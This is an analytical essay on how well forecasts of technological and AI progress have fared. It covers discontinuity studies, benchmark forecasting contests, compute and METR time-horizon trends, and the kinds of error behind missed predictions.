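AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, applied this method to 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. A jump of more than 10 years counted as substantial and one of more than 100 as large. Researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

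| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one substantial jump | 20 of 38 |
| Substantial jumps | 88 |
| Separate events that caused them | 63 |
| Events that caused a large and robust jump | 10 |

According to Grace (2020), who led the work, another five events caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years, and the other 48 were less clear. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps, about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive.

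These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly. It collected around ninety suggestions and investigated those for which it could find data. It describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of large ships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. A lasting change of pace can also be counted as a jump, because AI Impacts usually keeps the old trend until a third point confirms a faster one. For example, one superconductor in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum operating temperature, and the yearly improvement rose from 0.41 to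 5.7 degrees around the same time.

Missing records can also create apparent jumps. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argued that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump in a technology's performance. They pointed out that in a rapidly improving field, two recorded products may look far apart only because the ones in between are missing. AI Impacts' later results don't fully answer this objection, because its researchers used judgment instead of a statistical test to decide which jumps were robust.

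Neither of the two AI cases in the sample contained a jump of more than ten years. The cases were the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet's error rate in a 2012 image-recognition competition, though the earlier trend for AlexNet's case covered only two years. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds no convincing reason to expect large jumps in AI more often than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies".

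That base rate provides little reassurance about smaller jumps, because AI progresses so quickly. METR's time horizons double every 131 days, so ten years of progress would be 28 doublings, a factor of about 250 million. Almost no conceivable model could cause a jump that large. By one estimate, Claude Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months, which is a four-month jump by the same method. AI Impacts did not count jumps as small as one year, but companies and governments may care a great deal about a one-year jump in AI.

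### Progress in steps: electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for much smaller steps in the catalogues of two electronics distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. Their database has about 1.74 million product records, but their result on how long advances last comes from only 29 hand-picked capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips.

For each capability, the researchers found the level that the best 1% of products reached each year and kept a running maximum. They counted an increase of more than 26% from one usable year to the next as a substantial advance, and grouped advances in consecutive years into one episode. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. The share of single-year episodes stayed between 72% and 83% for thresholds from 12% to 100%.

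Large gains rarely came in consecutive years, but chance could produce the same pattern. If an advance occurs with probability p each year, independently of the year before, a share of 1 − p of all episodes will last one year. In a larger sample of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong counted 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. At that rate, independent advances would produce about 89% single-year episodes, more than the 77.8% they found among the 29 selected capabilities. Those 29 may have advanced more often, and a rate of about 22% would match the result.

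M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that showing that technology really moves in bursts would require comparisons with smooth progress and with rare random events. They found that, on average, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the gain over three years. But they measured this only for periods that began with a substantial advance, which guarantees a large gain in the first year.

Waiting times between advances gave no clearer evidence. The chance of a new advance seemed to fall as time passed since the last one, but the effect disappeared once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. They also left out waits that were unfinished when the record ended, which biases the sample towards short waits, as in the benchmark example.

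M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether the year of a capability's next advance can be predicted. They first used four facts about the capability's own history, such as its recent growth and the time since its last advance. They then added 20 facts about the surrounding market, including the number of products and the competition between manufacturers. The added facts made forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 later years used for testing. Advances that the model with the added facts rated 30% to 40% likely happened only 10% of the time.

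## Which forecasts went wrong, and why?

Forecasts of AI progress by specific dates have been both too low and too high. Professional forecasters greatly underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022, while OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute and several expectations for 2025 proved too high. Five kinds of error explain most of the misses: a curve of the wrong shape, an unnoticed change of pace, a baseline too short to support the estimate, a quirk of the test, and an uncertainty range that was too narrow. Many failed forecasts contain more than one of these errors.

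### Mathematics in 2021

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

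| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecast implied a log-odds gain of 0.67 by mid-2022, but the actual gain was 2.61, almost four times as large. The forecasters had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so the forecast would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

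The predicted curve had a reasonable shape, with the forecasts for 2022 and 2025 lying close to a straight line in log-odds. But nobody had the data to estimate the slope. One of Steinhardt's readers recalled that the only results available were from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without the later techniques of having a model write out its reasoning and compare several answers.

The same reader suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds and almost the same as on MATH. This shows that such a jump had happened before, but not that such jumps were common, because the reader chose the example after seeing the MATH result.

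The forecasters were also too confident. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

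Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group that had a strong forecasting record and faced no such limit. The MATH score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Forecasts improved with one more year of data. In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, which *AI forecasting two years in* compares with the outcomes. Both results were near the middle of what he expected, with MATH at his 41st percentile and MMLU at his 66th.

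### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A larger group made similar mistakes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI outcomes that did occur:

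| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would have missed on every question. The table therefore shows something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

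The participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

Forecasts of more distant events can't be scored yet, but their revisions suggest a similar bias. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, centred on the 2050s for AI with general human-level ability. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this date no longer seems plausible, although most of the assumptions that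 critics disputed have held up. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters were slow to respond to the evidence they had.

### OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months

OpenAI's best-known early trend erred in the other direction. In 2018, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, had used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet in 2012. OpenAI made no numerical forecast, but it warned against confidently assuming that the trend would end in the short term.

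The trend slowed soon afterwards. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) examined more than 100 notable systems and found that training compute doubled about every 6 months between 2010 and 2022, and about every 10 months for the largest models since late 2015. In that dataset, no system exceeded AlphaGo Zero's training compute until August 2021. By October 2021, four years after AlphaGo Zero, the largest model had used about four times as much compute. At OpenAI's rate, it would have used 18,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the doubling time for frontier language models since 2020 at 5.2 months.

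OpenAI's figure described the systems it had chosen fairly well. The larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for roughly the same period. But it has only 31 systems from that period, so the interval is wide, running from 2.8 to 6.2 months, and includes the later estimate of 6 months for the whole period. OpenAI selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and the AlphaGo programs came at the end of the record, where a few points affect the slope most. Google DeepMind had spent far more on them than anyone was spending on other systems.

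The document also contained the figures needed to set a rough upper limit on how long this growth could last. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were still far away. But at tenfold growth a year, a cost of $5 million reaches $1 trillion in a little over five years. If chips delivered 50% more computing per dollar each year, it would take only about a year longer.

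### The very fast 2025 that did not arrive

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt wrote in August that this could have produced a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by then. METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

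Going from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 to 8 hours in eight months would have required a doubling every 2.2 months. No estimate from earlier data was close to that fast, so the scenario depended on the expected effect of the new training methods. Greenblatt had considered it plausible, not likely, so the outcome doesn't refute a central forecast. He still treated it as important evidence and lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

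His new forecast, a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, soon looked too slow. Growth at that rate from GPT-5's horizon would have reached 4.8 hours by February 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two generations of models in a row had exceeded his expectations. It also puts the doubling time in 2025 at about 3.5 months, compared with his earlier estimate of 4.4 months (135 days).

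Some of the disappointment in August and some of the surprise in February came from the same measurement problem. On METR's revised set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes, 55% longer than the figure Greenblatt had in August. If his forecast starts from the revised figure, it gives 7.5 hours for February 2026, which is well within the interval for Opus 4.6.

*AI 2027* also expected a faster 2025. In February 2026 its authors published AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which found progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The individual results varied widely:

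| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of 80% time horizons, relative to the published graph | 1 | 0.66 |
| Growth of 80% time horizons, relative to a central simulation | 1 | 1.04 |

The last two rows describe the same data. The published graph contained an error, and when the authors used a typical run of their model instead, the horizons were almost exactly on schedule.

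The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. But it dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, so the higher grade does not by itself show that progress had sped up.

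Part of the shortfall existed when the scenario was published. The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, so the scenario started ahead of reality. Measuring "pace" with a single figure makes that initial gap look like slow progress afterwards.

### Claims of a wall

In late 2024, and again after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, commentators argued that AI progress had hit a wall. Few named a measure or a date, so their claims are harder to score than the forecasts above. Taken literally, "hitting a wall" means that frontier capabilities will stay flat or nearly flat.

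AI capabilities kept improving. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark from about 2% to 24%, less than two months after the benchmark was published. Epoch AI's ECI frontier has also kept rising, at more than twice the pace of models without reasoning. The longest time horizon rose from 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 to about 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Even the lower end of the interval for Mythos, 8.5 hours in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), is more than twice GPT-5's estimate.

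The slower progress of models without reasoning gives more support to a narrower version of the claim, that making models larger was no longer enough to keep up the faster pace. Greenblatt also thought that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, was bringing weaker returns than before. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had completed a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. The commentators who saw a wall may have been right about one source of progress and wrong to assume that nothing would replace it. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* argued in reply that many other paths would remain open even if current methods stopped working.

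The claims after GPT-5 that progress was slowing also rested on a single release. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that OpenAI might have aimed for a model that was cheap to run rather than the most capable one it could build. Such product choices can make a model look disappointing even when the underlying pace of progress hasn't changed. Ge and colleagues also predicted a slowdown, using a fitted S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, and their forecast failed at about the same time.

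### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of December was 24 hours. On 5 March, she wrote that this was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours.

The problem is visible in the doubling times that her forecast implied, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025:

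| Cotra's forecast | Horizon by the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 245 days |
| Median | 24 hours | 173 days |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 132 days |

Two weeks later, METR published a central estimate of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023. Cotra had therefore given growth at least that fast only about a one-in-five chance. She knew that progress might have sped up, but she started from the long-run rate and adjusted only slightly for the recent one.

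Cotra based her revision mainly on Claude Opus 4.6's performance. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. Cotra found it implausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She also cited projects outside the suite, such as writing a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), on which models had completed work that would take a person weeks or months.

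Another reason she expected longer horizons was that a team can divide a project of several months into parts, whereas a person can't usefully split up an hour of debugging. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a system that reliably handles two weeks of work might manage much longer projects. One of her colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. The two measures are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly after that.

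Later measurements support the direction of her revision. If horizons had been on track for her original median, the longest would have been about 8 hours in April, but Mythos was measured at roughly twice that. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, released in February and March, had horizons of only 6.4 and 5.7 hours. METR's suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we can't use it to determine whether 100 hours was a better guess than 40.

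Cotra's other forecasts from the same day have done better. She predicted that the top ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 during the year, which was close to an extrapolation of the trend. By 1 September, about two-thirds of the way through the period, the top score had reached 162.5, which is 57% of the predicted rise. This suggests that the surprise in the time horizons was partly specific to METR's tasks.

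She had also listed ten practical tasks, giving five of them about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year and the other five about 20%, which implies about five successes. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 13 August 2026), she counted two clear successes: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. She considered a simple visual novel a probable success and publishable mathematical research a success "in spirit", but no AI had organised a wedding.

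Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her tally supports this only weakly. She expected five successes over the full period, and three or four had occurred after 60% of it, which is between the expected rate and about a third faster. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.

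### A backtest from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A backtest applies a forecasting rule to past data and compares its prediction with what happened next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. Growth for a year with doubling time d, in months, multiplies this by

2^(12/d).

METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives a time horizon of 3.3 hours for February 2026, and a doubling time of four months gives 8 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both forecasts were too low, the seven-month one by 1.9 doublings and the four-month one by 0.6, but only the seven-month forecast falls below the interval.

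How well the faster rate did depends on which figure counts as the outcome:

| Outcome in February 2026 | Horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, METR's first figure | 14.5 hours | 3.1 months |
| Opus 4.6, after METR's software correction | 12.0 hours | 3.3 months |
| Opus 4.6, same slope for all models | 8.3 hours | 3.9 months |
| Opus 4.6, without public tasks | 7.2 hours | 4.2 months |
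| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 4.5 months |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks, adjusted for timing errors | 5.3 hours | 5.0 months |

AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gives the 14.5-hour figure, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. The backtest would have found the Gemini figure if Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 a month later. All six outcomes imply doubling times well under seven months, but some are above four months and others below. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, barely above the 66 minutes of December's GPT-5.2, so the large jump appears only at 50% reliability.

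The starting point is uncertain too. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon had been 90 minutes, the increase to 12 hours would have been three doublings, or one every four months.

Starting the forecast from o3 gives a similar result. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and its horizon was about two hours on METR's revised tasks. Doubling every seven months would bring the horizon to 6.6 hours a year later, and doubling every four months would bring it to 16 hours. Mythos had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. However, the two tests overlap by ten months, so they are far from independent.

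The four-month doubling time was available only in hindsight. In March 2025, forecasters had to choose between METR's headline estimate of seven months and its exploratory estimate of three. The three-month estimate predicts 16 hours for February 2026, which is proportionally closer to the measured 12 than the 3.3 hours predicted by the seven-month estimate or the 8 predicted by the four-month one. But the three-month estimate was based on only six models, and noise would often mislead a forecaster who routinely followed such estimates.

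If progress follows a random walk with yearly shocks of one doubling, a typical one-year forecast from a two-year record is wrong by 1.2 doublings. The point forecast of 3.3 hours was poor, missing by 1.9 doublings, but a forecaster who had allowed for such shocks would not have been very surprised by the actual 12 hours.

### Sorting the errors

| Error | Forecasts most affected |
|---|---|
| Wrong curve | *AI 2027*'s published graph of time horizons; the claims of a wall |
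| Missed change-point | The seven-month rate after 2024; Cotra's median for 2026 |
| Short or unrepresentative baseline | OpenAI's compute trend; MATH in 2021 |
| Test artefact | Greenblatt's reading of GPT-5; part of the jump to Opus 4.6 |
| Narrow intervals | MATH and MMLU in 2021; the 2022 tournament; Cotra's range for 2026 |

The categories overlap. METR's change of tasks also affected the estimates that made the seven-month rate look outdated, so a small part of the apparent missed change-point is a test artefact. For MATH, forecasters with a longer baseline might still have failed to anticipate the new prompting methods.

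Unlike the other errors, overly narrow intervals can be corrected without knowing what will happen. Forecasters in 2021 could not have been expected to predict a score of 50.3% on MATH, but with two or three results to go on, they could have given substantial probability to a score much higher than 12.7%. The usual remedy is to widen the range in both directions, but a range wide enough to cover every surprise is of little use to a planner.

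Another forecast went wrong partly because its starting value was out of date. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, participants expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, while revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. The outdated starting value and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the miss.

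### Did simple extrapolation beat judgment?

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on the 38 questions with known answers against two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

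This is weaker evidence against human judgment than it may seem, because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The 38 questions also covered subjects other than AI, including nuclear weapons and climate technology. On the MATH benchmark, a forecast of no change would have been even less accurate than the participants' forecasts.

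In the survey on 2025, 421 people predicted scores on five benchmarks a year ahead. Their medians were good:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
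| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the starting score for FrontierMath to 24% and for SWE-bench Verified to about 72%. Some participants therefore knew of a large jump that others had to predict. Most participants followed an AI newsletter, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were probably more optimistic about AI progress than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

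The participants' largest benchmark error, on Cybench, came partly from neglecting the trend. Epoch AI read the reasons they gave and found that some had not extrapolated earlier scores, while others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, some relied too much on the trend and assumed that scores would climb the steep part of an S-curve to about 90%. Epoch AI could not explain why scores stopped short of that, since faulty questions probably made up only 5% to 10% of the test.

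Extrapolation also did well in some other cases and badly in others. Extending o1's 39-minute horizon from December 2024 by eight months gives 1.4 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 2.6 hours with a four-month one. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes fell between the two, far below the 8 hours suggested by Greenblatt's arguments about new training methods. But for training compute after 2017, almost any sceptical guess would have been more accurate than the extrapolated trend.

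Simple extrapolation therefore has a good record over about a year, provided the trend is based on a reasonable number of data points. But forecasters still have to judge which trend to extrapolate. In early 2025, someone extrapolating METR's time horizons had to choose between doubling times of three and seven months, and in January 2026 Cotra compromised between a long-run trend and a recent one. In both cases, the choice of trend mattered more than any later adjustment.

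### Failures that people remember

Famous forecasting failures are a selected sample. If 200 forecasters each publish one perfectly calibrated 90% interval, about 20 outcomes will still fall outside their intervals, and critics will write about those. Someone who reads only about the misses could conclude that AI forecasting never works, even though the intervals were as reliable as the forecasters claimed.

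The cases above are a skewed sample of forecasts. The MATH forecast became well known because the result was a surprise, while Steinhardt's accurate forecasts a year later attracted less attention. Several of the best-documented misses come from people who graded themselves in public, such as Cotra and the *AI 2027* authors. Forecasters who did worse and said nothing are missing from the sample. Cotra placed third of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey, although she overestimated almost every benchmark and predicted only $17 billion in revenue.

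The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, which makes its record more informative than a selection of examples. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. These rates don't show how good the forecasts were, because they depend on how bold the predictions were. Getting half of them right would be impressive if each had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

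Measuring calibration requires stated probabilities and many resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, along with the lack of independent checks on influential models. Even a few hundred questions could produce a misleading score if most depended on the same thing, as the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament did.
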